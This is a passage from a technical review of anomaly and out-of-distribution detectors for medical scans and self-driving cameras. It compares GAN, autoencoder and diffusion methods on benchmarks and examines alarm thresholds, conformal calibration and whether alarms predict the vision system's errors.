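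The GANs did worse in an earlier benchmark, *BMAD* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which compared fifteen detectors on six datasets. Most of these detectors compare image features, computed by a network trained on everyday photographs, rather than rebuild pixels. One of them, PatchCore, stores the features of many small patches from healthy images. It gives a new patch a high anomaly score if the patch's features are far from the closest stored ones.

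| Images | f-AnoGAN | GANomaly | PatchCore | Best of the fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (BraTS2021) | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Liver tumours on CT | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.603 | 0.723 |
| Retinal fluid (RESC) | 0.774 | 0.526 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Retinal disease (OCT2017) | 0.734 | 0.705 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.832 |
| Tumour tissue under a microscope | 0.695 | 0.544 | 0.693 | 0.775 |

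Neither GAN came first on any dataset. Bao and colleagues give two reasons, both covered in the previous section. Generative models can reconstruct some anomalies, and pixel differences can miss changes in structure. They also acknowledge that they mostly kept each method's original settings, which may not suit these images. GANomaly's AUROC on OCT2017 had a standard deviation of 0.10 over five runs, so its result depends heavily on the random starting weights.

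Two careful benchmarks got very different results for f-AnoGAN on the microscope images. Cai and colleagues took these patches from BMAD and merged its validation and test sets, so the training patches were the same and the test patches almost the same. Yet f-AnoGAN scored 0.695 in one benchmark and 0.425 in the other, where it ranked tumour patches as more ordinary than healthy ones. Bao and colleagues used labelled validation images, including abnormal ones, to choose which version of each trained network to test, while Cai and colleagues had no validation set. That may explain part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in how the two groups built and trained the network.

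The two results for RSNA chest X-rays, 0.552 and 0.808, differ almost as much, but the test images also differ. Cai and colleagues used only lung opacity as the anomaly, while Bao and colleagues included a wider range of chest diseases.

### Liver scans and scans of other body parts

Woodland and colleagues tested how well StyleGAN2, a GAN designed for large, detailed images, rejects the wrong kind of scan. They cut 3,234 abdominal scans from 456 patients into 153,945 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, each showing part of the liver. They started training from a network that generated faces, and training took about four days on eight high-end graphics cards.

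To score a slice, they project it, which means searching for the best-matching code, as AnoGAN does. They then compare the slice with the generated image in three ways:

- Mean squared error averages the squared differences between matching pixels.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small areas, and is higher when two images are more alike.
- The Wasserstein distance compares how much of each brightness the two images contain, wherever it occurs. With equally many pixels, it is the average difference after sorting each image's pixels from dark to bright.

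For example, if a slice has pixel values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the generated image has 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.18, but the Wasserstein distance is zero because both images contain the same three values.

| Test images | Wasserstein distance | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Lung | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Head and neck | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
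| Cervix | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Liver with needles | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Liver with ascites | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The Wasserstein distance did best in every row except needles, where SSIM scored 0.01 higher. It ignores position, so its success on other body parts may be due in large part to differences in brightness. A lung slice contains far more dark air than a liver slice. Woodland and colleagues don't compare their detector with a check of the slice's brightness alone, which would need no GAN and might work nearly as well.

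The very low SSIM values are puzzling, since an AUROC of 0.02 means an almost perfect ranking in the wrong direction. One possible cause is the black area around the body, which the other two measures leave out. Another is that SSIM rises with similarity, so it has to be reversed to work as an anomaly score, and the paper doesn't specify whether this was done. If it wasn't, reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.02 to 0.98 for the brain and from 0.16 to 0.84 for ascites, but lower it to 0.29 for needles.

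Woodland and colleagues say the GAN was "completely unable to reconstruct" needles and ascites, which they call promising. But the AUROCs were modest, so this isn't enough for reliable detection. In the worst ordinary example, the GAN also failed to reproduce neighbouring organs with high contrast, and a harmless error of that size can hide a thin needle.

Woodland and colleagues report that segmentation models often fail on images with such artefacts, but the detector performed no better than chance on ascites when it used squared error.

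The test sets were small. The 150 slices with ascites came from three CT scans, and the needle slices came from 51 scans. The four non-liver sets had 250 slices each but came from 20 scans in total. The 1,000 ordinary test slices came from the same collection as the training slices. If the split was by slice rather than by patient, the GAN had trained on neighbouring slices of the same livers, which would lower the anomaly scores of the ordinary slices and make the AUROCs too high.

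### Diffusion models, fixed features and speed

The 2025 comparison by Cai and colleagues also covers newer ways to find disease. AutoDDPM, the diffusion model mentioned earlier, marks suspicious regions and redraws them from their surroundings. The feature autoencoder rebuilds an image's features, as computed by a network trained on everyday photographs, rather than its pixels. The simplest method, labelled "fixed features" here, doesn't rebuild anything. It fits a bell curve to the features that such a network computes from healthy images, and gives a high score to images whose features are improbable under that curve.

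| Images | f-AnoGAN | AutoDDPM | Feature autoencoder | Fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.808 | 0.836 | 0.911 | 0.870 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.702 | 0.674 |
| Brain tumours | 0.844 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.972 |
| Glaucoma | 0.808 | 0.724 | 0.846 | 0.805 |
| Skin lesions | 0.739 | 0.737 | 0.772 | 0.717 |
| Tumour tissue under a microscope | 0.425 | 0.807 | 0.397 | 0.732 |
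| Brain tumours (BraTS2021) | 0.851 | 0.845 | 0.816 | 0.728 |

AutoDDPM averages 0.796 and f-AnoGAN 0.746, but the whole difference comes from the microscope images. On the other six sets, f-AnoGAN averages 0.800 and AutoDDPM 0.794. The feature autoencoder is clearly better than both on those six, averaging 0.830. A plain autoencoder scored with the perceptual distance described earlier averages 0.829 on them and also works on the microscope images. f-AnoGAN's weakness on microscope images may depend on how it was set up, since it did much better on nearly the same patches in BMAD.

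AutoDDPM's advantage is larger when the task is to outline a lesion. Its Dice score on BraTS2021, given earlier, was about twice f-AnoGAN's.

Some newer detectors don't train on healthy scans from the hospital. Cai and colleagues tested AnomalyCLIP, which uses a model of images and text, without training it on their datasets. It reached 0.958 on the first set of brain tumours, well above f-AnoGAN, but only 0.518 on VinDr-CXR.

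*Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (Wan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) brings back something like a discriminator. It adds noise to part of a healthy image's code and uses a diffusion model to restore it. A classifier then learns to tell the original image from the restored one, and its output on a new image is the anomaly score. ALOCC's discriminator learned nearly the same task, but ALOCC's autoencoder learned to fool it. The diffusion model instead receives a training signal that favours restored images the classifier can still tell from the originals. This should keep the differences between them from disappearing, the problem that forced ALOCC to stop training early.

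Wan and colleagues report the best overall results among the detectors they compared on five datasets of brain, breast and chest images. f-AnoGAN was one of the older methods in the comparison, and it was not far behind several diffusion models:

| Detector | Brain tumours (BraTS2021) | Breast ultrasound | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.851 | 0.867 | 0.747 |
| AutoDDPM | 0.856 | 0.892 | 0.694 |
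| THOR (diffusion) | 0.861 | 0.899 | 0.753 |
| Dif-fuse (diffusion) | 0.830 | 0.876 | 0.798 |

f-AnoGAN's figures for BraTS2021 and VinDr-CXR match those of Cai and colleagues to the last digit, so they may be the same measurements and not independent support.

Speed is the advantage that GANs could most plausibly keep. A diffusion model such as AutoDDPM runs a large network many times per image, while f-AnoGAN and GANomaly need a single pass through each of theirs. However, other methods also need only one pass. Cai and colleagues list the arithmetic operations that each detector needs for one image:

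| Detector | Operations per image |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 30 million |
| GANomaly | 37 million |
| Fixed features | 1.8 billion |
| f-AnoGAN | 6.9 billion |

GANomaly needs little computation, but a plain autoencoder needs slightly less and had about the same average AUROC. f-AnoGAN needs almost four times as many operations as fixed features and, unlike them, requires training a generator. The speed advantage of GANs over diffusion models is also shrinking. The detector by Wan and colleagues uses a diffusion model during training but needs only the classifier to score a whole image. It runs the diffusion model again only to locate the anomaly, with one pass for each region it checks.

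## Turning a score into an alarm

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a score. Most published results are given either as AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, or at the threshold that works best on the test images. A hospital or a carmaker has to fix its threshold in advance, as Baur and colleagues did for brain lesions.

### Setting the threshold from ordinary images

The usual way to set the alarm threshold requires no anomalous images. The developer keeps some ordinary images out of training, scores them, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them would trigger an alarm. With 1,000 such images and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores.

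The images used to set the threshold must be new to the model because training lowers the reconstruction error on the training images. A threshold based on those errors tends to be too low for new images and to cause more false alarms than intended.

SelfOracle, the driving monitor in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), takes this risk. It fits a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to the autoencoder's errors on its training images and computes the threshold θ from the curve:

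θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

F(x) is the share of the curve that lies at or below x, and ε is the target false positive rate. In the paper's example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The average error is therefore 15/392, or 0.038, and the threshold for a 1% target is about 0.065. *DeepGuard* (2021) sets the threshold for another driving autoencoder the same way.

The curve is useful only if its upper end fits the real errors. In simulated driving under the training conditions, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder had a false positive rate of 4.6% for a 5% target, but 0.2% for a 1% target. A rate below the target means the threshold is higher than necessary, so the monitor misses more anomalies.

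### Why known anomalies flatter the result

A developer who has examples of anomalies can choose the threshold that best separates them from ordinary images, but the measured performance may not hold for other anomalies. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured this effect in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They tuned each detector on ordinary images and one set of outliers, then tested it on ordinary images and a third dataset containing different outliers.

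A classifier trained to separate the first two datasets was nearly perfect on them. With the third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold on an autoencoder's reconstruction error worked nearly perfectly when the ordinary images were handwritten digits, but much worse when they were more complex. Shafaei and colleagues left out GANs because they saw no settled way to set them up fairly.

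They also noticed that unfamiliar images can have unusually low errors, so their autoencoder rule flags both extremes:

(e − μ)² > τ

If the typical error μ is 0.04 and τ is 0.0004, the rule flags any error e below 0.02 or above 0.06. The rule could catch some of the images that an autoencoder rebuilds too well, but not those whose errors fall between those limits.

Benchmarks also overstate how well detectors would perform in use. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that benchmarks often set a new threshold for each set of outliers, while a deployed detector has only one. Suppose a threshold of 8 catches 95% of knee X-rays with 1% false positives, but catching 95% of blurred chest X-rays takes a threshold of 3, with 30% false positives. A results table would list both rates, but a detector with one threshold would have to accept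 30% false positives to catch at least 95% of each.

*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) warns of serious consequences when the known anomalies don't represent future ones, as in computer security, where new attacks keep appearing. Habib and colleagues' rescaling needed the correct label of every test image, which is even more information than a set of known anomalies provides.

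### False alarms when anomalies are rare

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. With a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would wrongly flag 1,080 of them. These frames would probably come in clusters, because something like an odd-looking bridge stays in view for a while. If each cluster lasted one second, the driver would still get 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average.

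Limiting the monitor to one falsely flagged frame an hour would require a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, which is too low to measure with 10,000 held-out frames.

Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 scans are OOD, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 9 OOD scans and 99 of the 990 ordinary ones. Its precision is 9/108, or about 8%, so staff would check eleven false alarms for every real one and may learn to ignore the detector.

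Catching the tenth anomalous scan as well would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 48%. When anomalies are rare, reducing false alarms therefore improves precision more than catching the few missed anomalies.

### The conformal adversarial autoencoder

Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that comes with a guarantee about false alarms. Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, combine one with an adversarial autoencoder. Their encoder predicts the image's class as well as its code, and the decoder uses both to rebuild the image. The method works as follows:

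1. The developer splits the ordinary images into a training set and a calibration set, and trains the autoencoder on the training set only.
2. The program rebuilds each calibration image and stores its reconstruction error.
3. For a new image, the program samples ten codes and decodes them, which gives ten rebuilt images and ten errors.
4. It compares these errors with the stored ones to compute a p-value.

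The p-value is the share of calibration errors that are at least as large as the new one:

p = number of calibration errors at least as large / number of calibration images

Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the average of the ten new errors is 0.08. If three calibration images have errors of 0.08 or more, p is 3/99, or about 0.03. The detector flags the image if p is below a chosen ε, such as 0.05. The paper's text states this inequality correctly, but its algorithm reverses it, which would flag the most ordinary images.

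Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues also tried weighting each pixel's error by how strongly that pixel affects the predicted class, which changed AUROC by less than 0.03. The table gives their results with the unweighted error. The last column uses a different method, explained below, to combine the ten errors.

| Ordinary images | Unusual images | AUROC, averaged errors | AUROC, martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
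| MNIST | MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Six MNIST digits | The other four | 0.943 | 0.932 |
| Six SVHN digits | The other four | 0.840 | 0.847 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four | 0.692 | 0.683 |

The near-perfect results come from easy comparisons. MNIST images are black and white while SVHN's house numbers are in colour, so checking for colour would separate most of them. On unseen CIFAR-10 classes, the closest of these tests to a new object on the road, AUROC was only about 0.69. Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues acknowledge that other methods did better on unseen classes and attribute the gap to their smaller network, which they chose for speed.

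The detector took 21 to 24 milliseconds per image on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. That is fast enough for video at 30 frames per second, but it was measured on the small digit images. All the detection results are AUROCs, so they don't test whether the false positive rate matches ε.

### What calibration guarantees

If a new ordinary image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. A detector that flags an image only in that case is guaranteed a false positive rate of 5%, however well or badly the autoencoder works.

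Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a formula that counts the new image too:

p = (1 + number of calibration errors at least as large) / (1 + number of calibration images)

In the example, p becomes 4/100, or 0.04. The correction matters most for strict targets. Suppose a developer with 99 calibration images wants a false positive rate of 0.1%. Without the correction, an image whose error exceeds all 99 has a p-value of zero and triggers an alarm. This happens to one ordinary image in 100, ten times the target. With the correction, p never falls below 0.01, so the detector never raises an alarm. The developer can then see that the calibration set is too small.

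The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital has just one. If many hospitals each calibrated with 99 images for a 5% target, nearly one in ten would have an actual false positive rate above 8%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a stated probability.

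A hospital may want to be 90% sure that its false-alarm rate stays below 5%. With 99 calibration images, it could flag a new image only if its score ranked in the top two of the 100, for an average false-alarm rate of 2%. With 999 calibration images, it could flag a score in the top 41 of 1,000, for an average of 4.1%. A larger calibration set therefore lets the hospital use a lower threshold and catch more anomalies. These figures assume that the images are independent, which is far from true of 999 slices from ten patients.

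This calibration doesn't guarantee that the detector catches anything. A program that gave every image a random score would pass it too, with 5% false alarms and a 5% detection rate. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without prior knowledge of the possible outliers. A large p-value also isn't evidence that an image is ordinary.

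With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, SelfOracle's convolutional autoencoder raised no false alarms, but it also missed all 526 stretches of simulated driving that led to a crash or to the car leaving the road. Its AUROC was 0.864, so it usually scored these stretches higher than normal driving, but the threshold was too high to flag any of them.

### Ten samples from one image

Instead of averaging the ten errors, the program can compute a p-value for each and combine them in a martingale, a running total from a series of fair bets. For a number b between 0 and 1, each p-value multiplies the stake by

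b × p^(b − 1)

With b = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. For ordinary images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average factor is exactly 1. The program multiplies the ten factors together, averages the product over all values of b to get M, and raises an alarm when M exceeds a threshold τ.

If the ten p-values are independent, M also averages 1 over ordinary images. So at most one ordinary image in 20 can reach an M of 20, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. In general, an alarm threshold of τ gives a false positive rate of at most 1/τ.

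That argument fails when all ten samples come from one image. A single p-value of 0.05 gives an M of about 1.8. If the ten samples are so alike that all have a p-value of 0.05, M is about 2,100. With independent p-values, at most one ordinary image in 2,100 could score that high. But one ordinary image in 20 has a p-value of 0.05 or less, and repeating that value ten times adds no evidence. The actual false positive rate would therefore be about 100 times the 1-in-2,100 bound.

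The ten p-values for an image are probably dependent, because all ten new errors come from that image, while the calibration errors come from different images. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that such p-values are independent because the samples are interchangeable, but the samples are interchangeable only with one another. Magesh and colleagues describe p-values from several different scores of one input as "highly dependent", and ten versions of the same score should be at least as closely related.

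In an ordinary simulated drive, Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder couldn't accurately reconstruct a speed-limit sign, and the p-values fell until the car had passed it. Extra samples average out the decoder's randomness, but a sign the decoder can't reconstruct is likely to be wrong in all of them.

M can still serve as a score if the developer also computes it for held-out ordinary images and sets τ from their ranks. The false positive rate then holds no matter how dependent the samples are. But detection may not improve, because M ranks images exactly as one p-value would if the ten p-values are equal. In the table above, the martingale and the averaged errors differ by at most 0.011, and neither is consistently better.

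Averaging has a smaller flaw. The program rebuilds each calibration image once but rebuilds each new image ten times and averages the errors. An average of ten errors varies less than a single error, so the ranks are not quite equally likely, even for ordinary images. Rebuilding every calibration image ten times and averaging the errors would fix this.

### Pooling evidence over frames

Successive frames add more information than repeated samples of one frame, but less than independent images would. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of ordinary frames and raises an alarm when two in a row are flagged. If frames were independent, this would cause a false alarm at one frame in 10,000, or about 11 times an hour at 30 frames per second. But if a flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, it causes one at 0.9% of frames, or 972 times an hour. Combining frames removes brief flickers,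 but an unusual sign that stays in view can still cause a false alarm.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested two ways to pool. The first samples a variational autoencoder several times per frame, computes M, and keeps a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + log M − δ)

The constant δ makes S shrink during ordinary driving. With δ = 6 and an alarm threshold of 156, frames with a log M of 4 keep S at zero. If log M jumps to 30, S grows by 24 per frame and triggers an alarm after seven frames.

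The second method uses a network trained to map ordinary images close to a fixed point, and scores each image by its squared distance from that point. Each frame gives one p-value, and the program computes M from the 10 or 20 most recent p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that frames are correlated but treat them as interchangeable within a short window.

In a simulation, a car with an emergency braking system trained in light rain approached a stopped vehicle. The calibration set had 2,040 images. In 108 test runs the rain stayed light, and in 92 it became heavier than in training.

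| Method | False alarms | Missed runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 samples per frame | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 frames |
| Distance, 10 frames, lower threshold | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 14.4 frames |
| Distance, 10 frames, higher threshold | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 frames |
| Distance, 20 frames | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 frames |

At 20 frames per second, a delay of 18.7 frames is 0.93 seconds. At its starting speed of 90 to 100 kilometres per hour, the simulated car covers 23 to 26 metres in that time. Pooling causes only part of the delay. The count starts when the rain first exceeds the training range, and because the rain increases gradually, the first frames counted look much like ordinary ones. A sudden obstacle might trigger an alarm sooner, but the experiment didn't include one.

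The error counts are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and they don't describe using a separate set of runs for this search. Even taken at face value, zero false alarms in 108 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 3.4% per run, the upper limit of the usual 95% confidence interval. If each run lasts about seven seconds, as in one of their examples, that rate would mean around 17 false alarms an hour.

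Sampling the autoencoder ten times took 37 milliseconds per frame. The distance method, which pools over frames, took about 2 milliseconds and, with 20 frames, also had a shorter delay.

SelfOracle pools more simply, by averaging the errors of recent frames. *CODiT* (2022) scores whole windows of time-series data and combines several p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms and assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues proved that Fisher's method causes too many false alarms when p-values for different images share a calibration set. With three test images per calibration image, a target false-alarm rate of 5% becomes an actual rate of 20.5%. For ten frames and 2,040 calibration images, their formula gives only 5.04%, so the correlation between frames is the larger problem in a short window.

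### New hospitals, new cameras

The rank argument no longer applies when the images come from a different scanner or camera. Suppose healthy scans at one hospital score between 10 and 20, the threshold is 20, and a scan with a stent scores 26. A second hospital's scanner adds 8 to every score. Healthy scans there score between 18 and 28, so most of them trigger an alarm. Raising the threshold to 28, based on local healthy scans, removes these false alarms, and the stent scan, which would score 34 there, still triggers an alarm.

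Recalibration works here because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Something similar may have happened to f-AnoGAN on MSSEG2015, where the scores were still informative even though much higher errors on healthy tissue would have made the old threshold useless.

If a detector no longer scores anomalies above normal images on new equipment, no threshold can help and the detector needs retraining. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, trained detectors on either simulated or real driving video and tested them on the other kind. For comparison, they rebuilt two earlier detectors, including the autoencoder of Cai and Koutsoukos. In six of eight such tests, these two had an AUROC near or below 0.5, so they ranked dangerous conditions no higher than ordinary driving.

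Feng and colleagues' own detector measures how objects move between frames instead of how the scene looks, and its AUROC fell by at most 0.064. Moving between simulated and real video is a bigger change than replacing a camera, so these tests probably overstate the usual drop in performance.

Smaller changes can still raise the false positive rate. In the SelfOracle simulation, adding rain, fog, snow and darkness raised the variational autoencoder's false positive rate from 4.6% to 11.9%, counting only driving that did not lead to a crash or to the car leaving the road.

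When several sites share one threshold, their combined false positive rate can hide differences between them. If two hospitals send equal numbers of scans and have false positive rates of 1% and 9%, the combined rate is 5%, which meets a 5% target even though one hospital gets nine times as many false alarms as the other. Separate thresholds solve this, but each hospital then needs enough calibration scans of its own.

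Scores can also drift at one site, for example after a software update, and the alarm rate gives some warning of this. A monitor set to flag 1% of 1,000 ordinary scans a day should raise about 10 alarms, so 60 would suggest that something has changed. Someone then has to look at the flagged scans to find out whether it was the scanner or the patients.

Recalibrating automatically on recent images is risky for the same reason. If 5% of those images are anomalies, a threshold set to flag the top 1% of scores would miss most of them, even if they have the highest scores. Recalibration also makes the new scanner's images count as ordinary, even if the network that outlines the liver fails on them. The hospital should therefore test that network on the new scans before raising the threshold.

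## Whether the alarm predicts errors of the vision system

A hospital with a well-calibrated threshold knows roughly how many ordinary scans will trigger an alarm, but not whether an alarm means that the network outlining the liver has made a mistake. Unusual images and wrong outputs often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### Four combinations of input and output

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
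|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | Clinic: a healthy liver with an accurate outline. Road: a car in daylight labelled "car". | Clinic: a liver with no unusual pathology and a poor outline. Road: a pedestrian in shadow labelled "road". |
| **Unusual input** | Clinic: a liver next to ascites with an accurate outline. Road: a car on a snowy night labelled "car". | Clinic: a liver outline that includes ascites. Road: a lost box labelled "road". |

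An OOD detector should flag everything in the bottom row, while a safety monitor should flag everything in the right-hand column. Errors on usual input can be a sizeable share of all errors. Seven of the 35 poorly outlined liver images in the review mentioned earlier showed no unusual pathology.

Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unusual. The network gets 60 of the unusual scans wrong and 3% of the ordinary ones. The detector flags 95% of unusual scans and 1% of ordinary ones, and within each group these rates are the same whether or not the network is right.

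| Scans | Number | Flagged | Network errors | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 99 | 297 | 3 |
| Unusual | 100 | 95 | 60 | 57 |
| All | 10,000 | 194 | 357 | 60 |

This is an excellent OOD detector, but it catches only 60 of the network's 357 errors, or 17%. A perfect OOD detector would also catch only 60, because it would flag all the errors on unusual scans and none of the 297 on ordinary ones. The share caught depends mainly on how often the network gets ordinary scans wrong. If that rate were only 0.1%, there would be about 10 such errors, and the same detector would catch 57 of 70 errors in total, or 81%.

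### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should test safety monitors on errors directly. They define a network's scope as the set of images that it gets right:

scope of f = all images x for which f(x) = Ω(x)

A network's scope is the set of images for which its output f(x) equals the correct answer Ω(x). Out-of-model-scope detection flags images outside this set. Retraining the network changes its scope, whereas the usual definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) image depends only on the task and the training data.

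It is also hard to say where OOD begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs looked different, but the classifier still labeled about four out of five correctly.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 categories) and SVHN as ordinary images, and combined each dataset with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, small changes designed to make a classifier fail. With two classifiers per dataset, this gave 54 tests.

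Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which set each image came from. When the unusual images showed new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed more when the unusual images were altered or attacked versions of familiar ones, and it rejected many of these images that the classifier had got right.

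These figures depend on how many unusual images a test contains. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the classifier gets about 630 of them wrong. If a test adds 10,000 images of new classes, the classifier gets all of those wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. A test with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images therefore makes OOD detection look far more useful than it would be in a clinic where unusual images are rare.

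The paper also compares six real monitors, none of which uses a GAN. Two use the classifier's internal features. One computes a Mahalanobis distance, and the other, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each feature in the training images and flags values outside it. The other four use the classifier's raw scores to compute either the largest class probability or "energy", which combines all the raw scores into one number. Both measures are tested with and without ReAct, which caps unusually large internal values.

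Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but not of OOD images. ReAct's benefit was also clearer for errors than for OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors. The statistical tests compared how consistently one monitor did better than another, so they don't show how many more errors the right choice would catch. Adjustable thresholds were also set to the values that worked best on the test images.

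The paper suggests fitting the monitor without the training images that the classifier gets wrong. In Outside-the-Box, a single misclassified image with extreme features can widen the accepted range. Removing the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

### When a correct output still deserves an alarm

Testing whether an alarm predicts the vision system's errors requires knowing the correct outputs. Benchmark datasets come with labels, so Guérin and colleagues consider this easy. But a hospital with a new scanner may have no expert outlines for its scans, and nobody can label photographs of an object that has yet to appear on a road. Even without labels, an OOD alarm can still warn that accuracy measured on older images may no longer apply.

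A classifier can also be right by luck. Suppose it recognizes some of the brightest CIFAR-10 photographs and picks one of the ten classes at random for the rest. An accuracy of 37.9% would then mean that it recognized 31% of the photographs and guessed another 7% correctly. A test of whether alarms predict errors counts an alarm on a lucky guess as false, although nobody should rely on that guess. Similarly, a chest classifier that finds no lung disease in a knee X-ray is technically right, but the radiologist needs to know that it received the wrong image.

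These are good reasons to flag unusual images even when the output is correct, but not to expect an OOD detector to catch errors on ordinary images. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images in tests on errors. Reporting results separately for OOD and ordinary images would show which errors a monitor misses.

### Predicting when a simulated car will crash

Failures are easy to count in a driving simulator. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* used one to test SelfOracle on three steering networks and three tracks, and counted any collision or departure from the road as misbehaviour. Each network drove two laps of each track under eight conditions: the original sunny weather, and seven combinations of rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle.

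An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the misbehaviour. The table gives totals for SelfOracle's variational autoencoder and for a rebuilt version of another monitor, DeepRoad's input validation. The false positive rate in the last column comes from the sunny drives.

| Monitor | Target false positive rate | Misbehaviours predicted | Precision | Actual false positive rate |
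|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 28% | 4.6% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 32% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad, rebuilt | 5% | 172 of 526 (33%) | 12% | 5.4% |
| DeepRoad, rebuilt | 1% | 110 of 526 (21%) | 11% | 4.0% |

The paper's introduction reports a 1% false positive rate alongside SelfOracle's 77% detection rate, but the detailed results report 4.6%. At the stricter setting, SelfOracle missed 44% of the misbehaviours.

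SelfOracle's reconstruction error predicted failures in this test with an AUROC of 0.924. But it may have done so mostly by detecting bad weather, since heavy rain and darkness raise the error and also make a crash more likely. A rain sensor might have predicted some of the same crashes. SelfOracle performed almost as well six seconds before a misbehaviour as it did nearer the event. Its developers suggest this was because the test drives contained a high level of unusual conditions throughout.

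DeepRoad is easy to mistake for a GAN-based monitor because its full title mentions GANs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, use a GAN to test steering networks before anyone relies on them. The GAN learns from ordinary driving footage and from online videos of heavy snow and rain, then repaints a sunny frame as a snowy or rainy one. The steering network processes both versions. Because the road is the same, the steering angle should hardly change, and the test counts an inconsistency when

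|angle for the original frame − angle for the repainted frame| > ε

If a steering network steers 2° to the left on a sunny frame and 9° on the snowy version made by the GAN, the 7° difference exceeds a limit of 5° and counts as an inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues found thousands of inconsistencies in three steering networks. The GAN could have caused some of them if it moved the edge of the road while adding snow.

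DeepRoad's input validation runs during driving and does not use a GAN. According to *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, an existing image-recognition network extracts features from each frame, and principal component analysis reduces them to three numbers. The monitor then measures how far these are from the nearest training images. SelfOracle's developers could not get the code, so they rebuilt the monitor from its published description. The monitor's weak results may partly reflect this rebuild, although they gave it five times as many training images as the original had.

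### Failures in good weather

A steering network can also fail in ordinary sunny conditions because of a fault in its training. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares SelfOracle with monitors that use a steering network's internal workings. The comparison covers 265 failures in three groups: drives in darkness or extreme weather; drives in milder rain, fog or snow; and sunny drives by networks with deliberately introduced faults.

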